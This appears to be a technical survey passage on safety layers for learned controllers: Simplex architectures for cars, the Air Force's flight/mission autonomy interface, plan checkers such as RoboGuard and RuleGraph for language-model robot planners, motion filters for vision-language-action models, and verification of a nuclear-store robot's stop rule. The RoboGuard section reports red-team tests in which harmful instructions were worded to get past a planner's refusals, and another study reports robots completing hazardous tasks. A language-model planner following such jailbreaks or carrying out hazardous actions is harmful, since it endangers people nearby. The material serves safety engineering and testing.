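Perception Simplex gives the safety software its own view of obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* describes it as a predecessor, in which a conventional algorithm groups lidar points into objects without machine learning. Under stated conditions, engineers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height y satisfies

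y ≥ kx + b,

where x is the distance, and k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres, for example, the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle 0.5 metres tall at up to 20 metres. A car with the same response time and braking as the shuttle above can stop within that distance from 10.8 m/s. For an obstacle 0.3 metres tall, the range falls to 10 metres and the safe speed to 7.2 m/s. The designers therefore can't set the car's speed limit until they decide the smallest obstacle it must be able to stop for.

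If the learned software misses a critical obstacle that the lidar algorithm finds, the car brakes to a full stop. The algorithm detects that something is there but does not identify the object or the lane, so the car may stop for a van parked safely beside its route.

### Sending constraints back to the planner

Synergistic Simplex reduces these unnecessary stops by adding a link in each direction between the learned software and the safety layer, which contains the decision module, the lidar algorithm and the fallback. The link back to the planner works as follows:

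1. The planner proposes an action, and the safety layer checks it against its constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
2. If the action fails, the safety layer converts the violated constraints into a form that the planner accepts, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new action.
3. The safety layer checks the new action in the same way. If it fails too, the fallback brakes.

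Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues prove that this procedure always returns a safe action, assuming that no unsafe action passes the check and that the car starts in the recoverable set. The car carries out either an action that passed the check or the fallback's action, so the guarantee holds even if the planner ignores or misinterprets the constraints.

The proof treats the car's state as fixed during the exchange. On the road, the car keeps moving while the planner works, so engineers also need a deadline for the planner's reply. They have to verify that the fallback will still work if the planner uses all of that time.

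The planner also needs an input for constraints. In their main tests, Bansal and colleagues used TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving network that outputs waypoints and control commands. The safety layer could read the network's estimates of lanes and obstacles but could not give it new constraints, so the team had to test replanning separately, with a different planner and simulator. An interface specification should therefore cover what the planner accepts as well as what it sends.

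### Letting the safety layer use learned lane positions

The other link gives the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. If the lidar algorithm finds an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car brakes. If the obstacle is in the next lane, the car only releases the throttle, and it ignores obstacles further away. Perception Simplex treats the whole field of view as the car's own lane.

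According to Bansal and colleagues, the safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit the safety layer from using unverified learned outputs in this way, because an error in the network could spread to the software that guards against such errors. They use a graph to work out when an exception might be acceptable. Each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning, and arrows lead from each function to those that depend on it. Each arrow has a probability that a fault will spread along it. The arrows cannot form a loop.

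Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault reaches the planner, f₂ the probability that a fault in the learned obstacle detector reaches it, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault reaches the safety layer through the new link. If both learned functions fail, the probability that the planner also fails is:

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer
- f₁ with Perception Simplex, because the lidar algorithm covers the missed obstacle
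- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new link, because a wrong lane position can now disable that protection

The table gives the results for f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5.

| Faulty function | No safety layer | Strict separation | With the lane link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

The argument for admitting lane positions is that the link leaves the original guarantee intact, which covers a fault in obstacle detection alone (second row). Bansal and colleagues add that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes, so the case in the last row was already outside the guarantee.

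The link is more dangerous than that argument implies. With strict separation, a car that has lost its lane position may drift, but the safety layer will still brake for an obstacle it detects. With the link, the safety layer may detect the obstacle but place it in the wrong lane and let the car hit it. In the example, the link makes failure five times as likely when both functions are faulty.

The link's effect depends on how often the two functions fail together. If each fails independently in one situation in 1,000, both fail in one in a million, and the link adds about 0.4 failures per million situations. But if low sun disables both in one situation in 10,000, the link adds about 40 per million.

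The design bars functions upstream of the obstacle detector from feeding the safety layer, because a single fault can then defeat both the detector and the safety layer, which is the case the guarantee was meant to cover. Suppose a program that removes raindrops from the sensor data before the network looks for obstacles also erases a child. If the safety layer uses the cleaned data, both detectors may miss the child. With strict separation, the model gives a failure probability of zero. If the detector's fault reaches the planner with probability 0.9 and the cleaning fault reaches the safety layer with probability 0.5, the failure probability rises to 0.45.

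Bansal and colleagues also exclude functions downstream of the obstacle detector, such as the planner. Sending the planned path to the safety layer would create a loop, which their model cannot represent, so they leave that case to future work.

### What the tests establish

The main tests used the CARLA driving simulator in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, Bansal and colleagues recorded the network's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each of three designs ten times in each of two situations.

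With an obstacle in its own lane, the car collided in every run when the unprotected network drove it. It had no collisions with Perception Simplex or the version with the lane link, but it didn't finish the route with either, because each run ended when the car stopped. This test supports the safety claim for a static obstacle.

With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex finished one of ten runs, the version with the lane link finished seven, and the unprotected network finished all ten. None of them collided, because the obstacle was not in their way, so this second test measures unnecessary stops and provides little evidence about safety. The successful runs with the lane link took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected network, which drove too fast for the safety layer to guarantee a stop.

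In the replanning test, which used the nuPlan simulator, the car finished 29 of 39 runs. The car succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the zone where the safety layer would brake. The paper gives no collision count for this test and no result for the same planner without the link, so the improvement from replanning is unknown. No test used both links together.

The guarantee also assumes working sensors and static obstacles. It extends to obstacles moving away from the car, which helps on a motorway, but not to a pedestrian who steps into the road. The tests also assumed correct lane detection, so they did not cover the case in which the link raises the risk to 0.505.

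The claim of independence is the weakest part of the argument. The paper counts two functions as independent if no chain of arrows leads from one to the other, so two functions can pass this test even if both depend on a third. TransFuser++ produces its lane and obstacle estimates within one network, from the same camera and lidar data. If engineers drew the shared parts of the network as a separate node, the diagram would show that a fault there could make the network miss an obstacle and also give the safety layer the wrong lane position. The rule against upstream functions was meant to prevent this kind of failure.

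A stricter rule would forbid the two functions from sharing any source whose failure could affect both. Taking lane positions from a stored map and a separate positioning system would come closer to meeting this rule. Alternatively, engineers could let the learned lane estimate add braking but never reduce it. That would be safer but would give up the link's main benefit, which is preventing unnecessary stops.

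### Separating hardware and timing

A well-specified message gives no protection if a fault in the network can overwrite the decision module's memory or stop the module from running. Engineers who put both on one computer separate them with *partitions*. Hardware memory protection confines each program to its own region of memory, and a fixed schedule gives each program its own time slots, however much work the other has to do.

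The decision module in Jäger and colleagues' robot took about 4 milliseconds at worst, so a schedule might reserve 8 milliseconds for it. The slot has to cover the longest time the module could need, which may exceed the longest time measured. Programs on a shared chip can also slow each other down by competing for memory, even when they run in separate time slots. A second processor avoids most of this interference, but a failure in a shared power supply or cooling system could still disable both processors.

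Separate computers do not help if the network can send commands directly to the motors. The motors should accept commands only from the decision module, either because no other device is wired to them or because their electronics reject every other sender. Engineers need to apply the same rule to maintenance ports and remote-control links.

A *watchdog* is a hardware timer that the decision module has to reset at regular intervals. If the module stops, the timer runs out and a separate circuit starts the fallback. With a limit of 120 milliseconds, a car at 10 m/s could travel 1.2 metres before the watchdog acts, so the switching rule has to include that delay. The fallback must not depend on the failed computer, so a car's brake unit might store its own stopping routine.

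A simple watchdog misses some faults. A program stuck in a short loop may keep resetting the timer, so some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault. No watchdog will detect that a module has calculated the wrong stopping distance if the module runs on time.

Messages between the computers also need protection. A sequence number lets the receiver detect lost or repeated messages, and a sender identifier lets it detect messages from the wrong source. A checksum, which is a number calculated from the message's contents, lets it detect corruption. A randomly corrupted message has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching a 32-bit checksum. But an attacker can calculate a valid checksum for a false message, so a vehicle with outside connections also needs cryptographic authentication.

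Engineers should attach these protections as close to the sensor as possible. If a relay computer keeps resending an old camera image with a new sequence number and timestamp each time, the messages will pass every check while the car drives towards something the image does not show.

### The US Air Force's standard interface

The US Air Force uses this kind of division when buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters. Slides in the Department of the Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) assign "flight autonomy" to the aircraft's maker and "mission autonomy" to a software supplier. In the transcript of the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), Colonel Timothy Helfrich describes flight autonomy as the parts "highly coupled with your flight and safety critical software". Mission autonomy supplies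 the tactics and decisions that a pilot would otherwise provide.

The two parts connect through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026) describes it as a messaging standard that works across different aircraft. The paper also mentions a test harness and says that recent work on the standard reduces integration risk through "testable pre-conditions and field validation". Such preconditions resemble the assumptions in an interface contract.

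In February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A prototype flew under mission software from Shield AI and then switched to Anduril's own without landing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports that, according to Anduril, both programs carried out the same test points. *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force had awarded contracts for the aircraft and software by June.

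The flight is good evidence that software from two companies can use the same interface, but it does not show what the flight software would do with a dangerous command. In these public descriptions, the Air Force does not explain whether the flight software checks each command against a recoverable set, or which side has final authority if the two disagree. The division would be a Simplex architecture only if the flight software can reject unsafe commands and has a verified fallback.

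The Air Force's claims about safety also differ. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, from July 2026, says that A-GRA and a companion standard for mission equipment allow software updates "without impacting airworthiness". Liu and Noble make as strong a claim only for the companion standard, and claim "reduced" impacts for A-GRA.

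Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit developing tactics for these aircraft, describes testing whether the mission software can keep an aircraft in its airspace and away from other aircraft. If those tasks depend even partly on the mission software, a bad update could cause a collision even when the certified flight software works as designed. An independent check of airspace limits and separation on the flight side would reduce that risk.

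Aircraft and programs can still differ when they share a standard. Liu and Noble report that users of a wider Air Force command standard have added their own extensions, so messages need translation between versions, and each translation can lose or change information. A planned new version will have a common core of messages.

Moving software to another aircraft also takes more than matching message formats. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* advertises swaps between aircraft "in hours rather than months", while Ben Bradley of Shield AI told Air & Space Forces Magazine that integration with a new aircraft takes weeks. Part of that time may be spent accounting for differences in how the aircraft fly. If one jet needs 2 kilometres to turn round and another needs 3, the same valid command to turn 2.5 kilometres from an airspace boundary would keep the first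 jet inside the boundary but send the second across it.

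## Checking plans made by language and vision-language models

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data so that it can serve many tasks. Language models and vision-language models are the best-known kinds. As the first section noted, a stopping-distance check can't use their output directly. A language model that plans for a robot might write a list of calls such as *goto(kitchen)* and *grab(cup)*, which software can compare with written rules. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction straight into small arm movements without a readable plan, so software can only calculate where the gripper will go.

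These models are also slow to respond. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, ran the vision-language-action model π0.5 on a simulated arm that needs a command every 50 milliseconds. The model took 243 milliseconds to produce each batch of eight commands. A language model that reasons before answering may take several seconds, and the time varies with the instruction. A faster layer therefore has to protect the machine while the model computes its response.

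The hazards change too. *Semantic hazards* depend on what the objects are and who is nearby, as well as on distance. For example, a pan on a table is dangerous only if it is hot and a child can reach it. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies these hazards using pairs of simulated scenes that require much the same arm movement but differ in meaning. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a hob.

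Chen and colleagues trained four vision-language-action models on safe scenes only and tested them early and late in training. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. The completion rate of one model, π0, rose from 0% to 24% on a safe pouring task and from 0% to 18% on the matching task of pouring liquid onto electronics. The effect also appeared on a physical arm. Improving a robot's skill therefore doesn't necessarily make it safer, and something outside the model has to detect hazards.

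### One instruction, step by step

Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot, "Move the soup to the table and bring me the blue cup." The soup is in a pan on the hob, and a child is sitting at the table.

The engineers have already written a rule: keep hot objects away from children. Before a program can apply it, they have to define "hot" and "away". They could write a typed constraint, which gives each quantity a unit: an object above 50 °C must stay at least 1 metre from any child. Or they could use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. With G meaning "at every moment", the rule becomes

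G ¬(hot(x) ∧ near_child(x)),

or "at no moment is object x both hot and near a child". Temporal logic can also express order, such as switching off the hob before leaving the kitchen.

The software then has to link words such as "soup" and "child" to particular things in the room, which roboticists call grounding. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan checker, RoboGuard, that does this with a scene graph, a map of objects and places. Links in the graph show which places connect and where the robot can reach each object. In the kitchen, "soup" is linked to pan_1, which is on hob_1, and "child" to child_1, who is beside table_1. The robot has no thermometer, but the hob was on ten minutes ago, so the software marks the pan as hot.

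The language model proposes eight calls:

goto(hob_1), grab(pan_1), goto(table_1), puton(pan_1, table_1), goto(shelf_1), grab(cup_2), goto(user_1), give(cup_2)

The checker simulates the plan's steps to confirm that each is possible. For example, the gripper must be empty before it grabs the cup. The checker also converts the rule into a small state machine and feeds in the plan one step at a time. At the third step the robot arrives beside the child with a hot pan, so the state machine enters its "violated" state and the plan fails the check.

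A hazard can also lie between two steps. If the user had asked for the pan to go on a worktop beyond the table, *goto(worktop_1)* would look harmless even if the route passed the child's chair. In *GARV*, Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) address this by expanding each *goto* into the places the robot passes through. In 28 test cases on small maps, this exposed all 12 hazards they had hidden between steps and still gave the right verdict in the other 16 cases. Checking an expanded plan took 0.7 milliseconds on average, excluding the time to work out the route.

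Das and colleagues also tested RoboGuard with a language-model planner in 14 cases. RoboGuard accepted two plans whose routes led through a forbidden area. If the navigation software can choose between several routes, the checker has to examine all of them. In five other cases RoboGuard gave no verdict, because the planner sent an object and a question where the checker required a single value. An interface contract could have exposed that mismatch before the test.

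After a failed check, the system can repair the plan or reject it. The validator in *SafeInferCom* (2026) classifies a plan as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. The soup plan is unsafe. Without its first four steps, it would be safe but incomplete, so the robot could bring the cup and explain why the soup is still on the hob. The checker could also send the violated rule back to the planner, which might propose the worktop instead. Some systems constrain the plan while the language model is still writing it. SELP does this, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026).

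If the child has left the room, the checker approves the original plan, but the child could run back while the robot is carrying the pan. At 1.5 m/s, the child would cover 4.5 metres in the three seconds that a new plan might take, but only 7.5 centimetres in a 50-millisecond control cycle. A fast layer below the planner should therefore track the child in every cycle and enforce a minimum distance while the gripper holds the pan. It could use a barrier function, and it needs only positions and a distance, not a definition of "hot". If the child still gets too close, the fallback should hold the pan still, because dropping it would be worse.

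### Tests of plan checkers

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard on a wheeled robot whose planner used the language model GPT-4o. They wrote 70 harmful instructions, such as blocking an emergency exit, worded to get past the planner's own refusals. In 210 simulated trials, 92.3% of harmful instructions succeeded without RoboGuard and 2.3% succeeded with it. The robot completed every safe task either way. On a real robot, the success rate for 35 harmful instructions fell from 100% to zero, and all ten safe tasks succeeded.

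These figures don't measure how dangerous the robot would be in ordinary use. When Ravichandran and colleagues made the same harmful requests plainly, only 1.3% succeeded without RoboGuard, because the planner refused nearly all of them. The evidence that RoboGuard doesn't reduce task success is weak, because a checker that wrongly blocked one safe task in ten would still pass ten safe tasks in a row about a third of the time.

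Longer instructions are harder to check. In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) wrote 97 instructions, most of which combined harmless tasks with a single harmful task. They counted an instruction as handled correctly only if the robot completed every harmless task and refused any harmful one.

| Checker | Harmful outcome in the plan | Handled correctly |
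|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| One language model judging the whole plan | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| RoboGuard | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 83.5% |

RuleGraph, the team's own method, splits the instruction into parts, discards the harmful ones, makes a separate plan for each relevant rule and then merges the plans, checking at each stage. The other checkers mostly accepted or rejected an instruction as a whole, so they blocked most of the harm but also most of the useful work. RuleGraph also completed all 40 instructions in an entirely harmless set.

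Finding no harmful plans across 97 instructions is consistent with a true harmful-plan rate of up to about 3%. The same team designed the method and the test set. RuleGraph also relies on language models for its safety judgements, so the result is empirical and does not prove that its plans are safe.

A checker without a language model is easier to verify but may catch fewer kinds of problem. The checker in *SAGE* (2026) tests whether each step is possible and repairs any that isn't. It would catch an attempt to put something into a closed cupboard, but not an attempt to put a hot pan beside a child, because that step is possible. It raised the share of successful steps by 11 percentage points for a planner with no other safeguards, but had no significant effect on planners that already structured their work.

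### When the rule itself is wrong

In RoboGuard, a language model writes a rule for each scene, and the state machine enforces whatever rule it receives. If the language model gets the rule wrong, the state machine can enforce the wrong rule exactly as written.

Taheri and colleagues traced every harmful plan that got past RoboGuard to an incorrect rule. In one case, the instruction included leaving an oven on with its door open. The language model should have forbidden switching the oven on, but it wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids switching it *off*. In another case, the robot was to remove a carbon monoxide detector from its outlet. The rule forbade switching the detector off but not moving it, and required the detector to end up on a closet shelf.

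Translation error rates vary widely between tests. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o produced a formula with the right meaning only 14.7% of the time, even with five examples. The main problem was grounding, as the model often used names that did not match the ones supplied, or invented new ones. *GinSign* (2025) reports that earlier translators got the logical structure right in 95–100% of cases, but the one that also attempted grounding was fully correct in only 38.8% of warehouse cases.

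Newer models do better on some tests. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that they translated most of its requirements accurately but often reversed the if-then condition in one of them. A single reversal can be dangerous. For example, reversing "if the pan is hot, it is away from the child" gives "if the pan is away from the child, it is hot", which permits a hot pan beside the child.

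One reply is to have people approve the rules. Before the robot goes into service, engineers can review a general rule about hot objects, along with examples of plans that it accepts and rejects. They would probably notice that the oven rule was backwards. But they cannot approve every grounded rule, because the scene keeps changing. In one test, RoboGuard had no grounded rule about a person until the robot found someone and added them to its map. A practical compromise is to keep the approved rules fixed and let the software fill in only the objects, which leaves grounding as the main risk.

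Grounding therefore needs a source of information independent of the planner. RoboGuard's language model never receives the user's instruction, so a user can't use it to make the model drop a rule. But in the experiments, that model and the planner both used GPT-4o and relied on the same map. If the map omitted the child, neither would account for the child. In the kitchen, a separate person detector could supply the child's position, and a thermal camera could check the pan. Asking one model several times and taking a vote, as SELP does with its formulas, helps less because the answers may all contain the same mistake.

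Designers can also treat unknowns conservatively, as the kitchen robot does with the pan's temperature. This makes the system somewhat less useful. If the robot cannot tell that a pan has cooled, it may never clear the table while a child is in the room. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) applies selective conformal prediction to the translation itself. In selective prediction, a model declines to answer when it is too uncertain, so the request can go to a person.

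Zheng and colleagues similarly propose in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that foundation models draft rules but not validate them. Other tools would check that each draft has correct syntax and types, does not contradict itself, traces back to a system requirement and matches how the system behaves. These checks would catch many errors but would not reveal a rule that nobody thought to write. For semantic hazards, designers can claim the risk reduction they have measured, but any formal guarantee holds only relative to the rules and the map.

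### Safety layers for models that output motion

A vision-language-action model produces no list of steps to check, so designers put a safety filter between the model and the arm. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built one called AEGIS. A vision-language model identifies the most important obstacle from the instruction and a camera image. Other software locates the obstacle and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and a barrier function keeps the gripper outside the ellipsoid. The filter calculation takes 0.36 milliseconds per step.

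Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5 in 1,600 simulated episodes with stationary obstacles. Identifying obstacles with a vision-language model is too slow to repeat in every control cycle, so a filter that relies on this step can have outdated obstacle positions when something moves. Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to the same benchmark and compared their own filter, KNOWS, which tracks every object, with one that locates an obstacle only once, at the start. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision and the share in which the robot completed its task, averaged over four groups of tasks unless stated otherwise.

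| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, stationary obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| AEGIS, long tasks only | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Moving obstacles, located once | 76.3% | 70.8% | 69.4% | 63.5% |
| Moving obstacles, tracked by KNOWS | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |

AEGIS raised task success on average, partly by reducing collisions, which can knock an obstacle in front of the object the arm needs. But on long tasks, success fell by 8 percentage points. Hu and colleagues found that the filter sometimes moved the arm into positions that were rare in the model's training data, after which the model behaved erratically.

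Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the software has found the right obstacle and enclosed it completely. Nearly a third of episodes still had a collision. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions mainly to perception errors, and occasionally to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover.

Any such filter must also let the gripper touch the object the robot is meant to pick up. KNOWS identifies this object from π0.5's attention, an internal signal of which parts of the image the model is using. If the signal is unclear, KNOWS treats the whole scene as obstacles. Using attention is fast, but it makes the filter depend on the model it guards. If π0.5 reaches for a wine glass instead of the cup, the filter may exempt the wine glass. KNOWS also needs 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds in each control cycle, which leaves almost no margin for delay.

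Neither filter would stop a robot from gently placing a hot pan beside a child, since nothing collides. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language model to judge whether an action was hazardous, and found that this safeguard missed the hazards that the model failed to recognize.

### GURU: what exists and what is still a design

GURU, which the company MSBAI described in November 2026, is the system from the first section with a rules engine between learned agents and validated solvers. It gives language models a much smaller role. They translate a user's request into records of each value's type, unit, limits and source, but make no consequential decisions. The rules engine applies hard limits regardless of how highly a learned model scores an action. If another learned model proposes an action that breaks one of these limits, the engine can block it, switch to a fallback or refer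 it to a person.

The records make some translation errors easy to catch, such as a speed in the wrong unit. But a plausible wrong value would pass the same checks, so the user still has to confirm that the record matches the request.

*GURU* distinguishes between what the company has measured and what it plans:

| Application | Demonstrated | Not yet demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating airflow around aircraft | 74 of 100 runs on new shapes reached a converged solution | The rules engine's effect on the current version |
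| Rerouting aircraft around falling debris | Replay of recorded flights, and an artificial encounter with perfect information | Live use |
| Directing teams of simulated aircraft | Rules that reject tactics when too few aircraft or radio links remain | A hard limit on the distance between aircraft |
| Controlling a small nuclear reactor | A simplified simulated controller, and physics models that match published experiments | The gate that would reject a dangerous command |

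The airflow result is a large improvement on the earlier version, which converged in under 1% of runs. But most of the gain came from a new method of building the simulation grid and from learned choices of settings, so the result is weak evidence of what the rules engine contributed. In an earlier experiment that isolated the engine's contribution, removing its constraints lowered a measure of grid quality near the aircraft's surface from 98% to 85%. That supports the use of explicit rules, but the experiment measured only simulation quality and did not test whether the rules make a machine safer.

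For the aircraft teams, which lack this limit, further training raised mission success from 56% to 70% of simulated runs, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1% to 3.9%. The controller optimizes separation between aircraft as one of several objectives, so it can trade a higher risk of collision for reaching the target.

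## Verifying the decision module

A decision module can be small enough to verify completely, but a proof covers only what engineers have written down in logic. The work runs in this order:

1. Write the requirement as a formula.
2. Build a model of the module's logic that a tool can analyse.
3. Prove that the model satisfies the formula.
4. Show that the code on the machine behaves like the model.
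5. Check that the sensors, processor and actuators meet the proof's assumptions about timing and hardware.

The published studies concentrate on the proof, so an assessor is more likely to find weak points in the link between the proof and the code, and in the assumptions about hardware.

### Turning a sentence into a formula

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) works through most of this sequence for a four-wheeled robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The robot's navigation software runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot programs, and plans routes with probabilistic methods that can occasionally produce unsafe motion. The decision module is a separate safety function that reads the lidar and overrides the navigation software when the robot gets too close to something. Its fallback is to stop the robot.

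The requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Benjumea and colleagues entered it into FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English and translates it into temporal logic. A FRET sentence has slots for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. Their sentence reads, in effect, "whenever *too_close*, the agent shall eventually satisfy *stopped*", and FRET translated it into

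G (too_close → F stopped).

G means "at every moment", as in the rule about the hot pan, and F means "now or at some later moment".

In the process, "immediately" has become "eventually". FRET can express deadlines, but the model checker that Benjumea and colleagues used next cannot check them. A robot satisfies the formula if it stops an hour after detecting a wall, even if it has already hit the wall. A robot that stops for an instant and then drives on also satisfies it, because the formula does not require the robot to stay still.

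A closer translation would require the robot to stop within, say, 0.2 seconds and stay still until the obstacle has gone. Checking this requires a verification tool that supports clocks. Benjumea and colleagues suggest extracting the agent's code and checking its timing separately, as earlier work on vehicle platoons did.

### Model checking the agent

The safety function is a BDI agent written in Gwendolen, a language designed for agents that engineers intend to verify. The agent has a single rule. When it acquires the belief *too_close*, it performs the action *stop_moving* and then adds the belief *stopped*.

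Benjumea and colleagues checked this rule with the model checker AJPF. Each time the agent reads its sensors, AJPF branches on what the agent might perceive and follows every branch. If a sequence of events violates the formula, AJPF reports it as a counterexample. AJPF runs the agent program itself, so engineers don't have to write a separate model of the agent, but they must replace the sensors with a substitute that supplies beliefs directly.

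AJPF confirmed that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. The agent adds the belief *stopped* itself, immediately after sending the command, so the check in effect establishes that the rule runs to its end. If the cable to the motors had broken, the agent would still believe that the robot had stopped, and the formula would still hold.

A stronger design would add *stopped* only when the wheel sensors report zero speed. The proof would then fail until the engineers added an explicit assumption that the motors obey the command, which they could support with tests.

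Engineers also need to confirm that the condition in a formula can become true during the check. The substitute environment printed in *Safe-ROS* supplies only the belief *stopped*, at random. If no other part of the environment supplies *too_close*, the formula holds trivially because its condition is never true. A second query would show whether the agent can ever believe *too_close*.

### Proving the override

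The agent sends its stop request to a short Python program between the navigation software and the wheels, rather than controlling the motors itself. The program normally forwards each velocity command unchanged, but after a stop request it sends a velocity of zero instead.

Benjumea and colleagues verified this logic by deductive proof, in which engineers attach a contract to each piece of code and a theorem prover tries to prove that the code satisfies it. The team wrote the logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. The contract requires the output to be zero if a stop has been requested and to equal the input otherwise. Dafny automatically proved that the code meets both requirements for every possible velocity command, which testing could not do.

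However, the proof applies to the Dafny version, not to the Python program that the robot runs. Benjumea and colleagues wrote the Dafny version by hand as a model of the Python program.

In the Dafny model, a stop request only sets a flag, and the zero command goes out when the next navigation command arrives. If navigation commands came ten times a second and the robot were moving at 0.5 m/s, it could travel 5 centimetres before the zero command went out, which is the entire distance in the requirement.

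The Dafny model and the Python program also differ in how a stop ends. In the model, a stop request lasts until another message cancels it. In the program, according to its description, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive. If the link to the agent failed during a stop, the modelled robot would stay still, but the real one might start driving again. A safer rule would stop the robot whenever messages stop arriving, as a watchdog does.

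Engineers can reduce mismatches between the model and the code in several ways. They can generate the Python from the verified Dafny, which removes most copying errors but requires trusting the compiler. They can verify the running code directly, as AJPF does with the agent. Or they can feed the same recorded messages to the model and the code and compare the outputs, which takes little effort but covers only the situations in the recording.

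### From the lidar to the wheels

A stop depends on six links, and the two proofs cover only part of that chain:

| Link | Evidence | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar detects the obstacle | Tests of the whole robot | Which objects does it miss? |
| Java code compares the distance with 5 cm | Tests of the whole robot | Where does the 5 cm start? |
| Agent orders a stop | Model checking of the program | How soon? |
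| Order travels from Java to ROS | Tests of the whole robot | What if it is late or lost? |
| Python program replaces the velocity command | Proof about a Dafny model | Does the Python match? |
| Motors stop the robot | Tests of the whole robot | Over what distance? |

The Java code determines when the agent acquires the belief *too_close*. The version printed in *Safe-ROS* compares the smallest lidar reading directly with 0.05 metres. A lidar measures distance from itself, so unless other code corrects for the robot's body, the bumper could touch a wall while the reading is well above 0.05 metres. Neither proof would reveal this, because the model check replaces the Java code and the Dafny proof starts after the agent has decided.

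The timing needs a separate calculation. Suppose the scan, the agent and the messages take 0.2 seconds in total, and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². A robot moving at 0.2 m/s travels 4 centimetres before it starts to brake and 1 centimetre while braking, so it stops just in time. At 1 m/s it would need 45 centimetres. The 5-centimetre rule keeps the robot off the wall only if something else limits its speed, and the requirement should include that limit.

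Both systems share the lidar, the computer and the program that flattens the lidar's three-dimensional data into a two-dimensional scan. If the flattened scan omits a low pipe, the navigation software may plan a path through it, and the agent will never register that the robot is too close to it. If the computer freezes, both the agent and the Python program could stop working. Benjumea and colleagues shared the hardware because their resources were limited, and they write that a final version should have separate computers and redundant sensors. They also note that nobody has verified the underlying operating system to functional-safety standards.

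### Tests of the robot and their limits

Benjumea and colleagues tested the robot on a mission to visit three inspection points and return. In a simulated waste store, the agent had to stop the robot so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep the robot's paths out of unsafe areas, but the agent still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

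These tests are good evidence that the parts work together and that the navigation software needs a guard. They are weaker evidence about distance and delay because the published account omits the number of runs, the robot's speed and where it stopped.

Benjumea and colleagues say that their guarantee applies mainly to the agent's internal decisions and does not cover perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators. They add that a robot may still be in danger if it stops near a hazard, and that they have not established how the safety of the whole system follows from its two parts. Nuclear site operators or regulators would also have to accept the verification tools.

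Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could do the same job as their single rule. For a robot that only has to stop, the cut-off would probably be the better choice, since it needs neither an agent nor a message link. The agent becomes worthwhile when the robot needs more complex responses, such as driving back to a door along stored waypoints, which the team plans to add.

### Soar agents

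Engineers have to translate a Soar agent before they can run it in a standard model checker. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote an automatic translator for their air-taxi copilot. Soar repeatedly proposes possible actions, selects one and applies it. The translator reproduces this cycle with two states, one for selecting a rule and one for applying it. For example, one Soar rule proposes a take-off action if the aircraft is in its take-off phase, flying vertically, with the throttle below 0.9. The translator turns this rule into one line in a list of conditions and results.

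Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran 24 queries on the scenario with an unreliable position sensor and 26 on the aborted landing. The whole process, including simulation and an analysis of how the pilot and copilot interact, revealed nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translation and two in the requirements. In one design error, the conditions covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle rose past its maximum of 1.0. Simulations can easily miss an error that occurs at only one value, but a model checker covers every value in its model.

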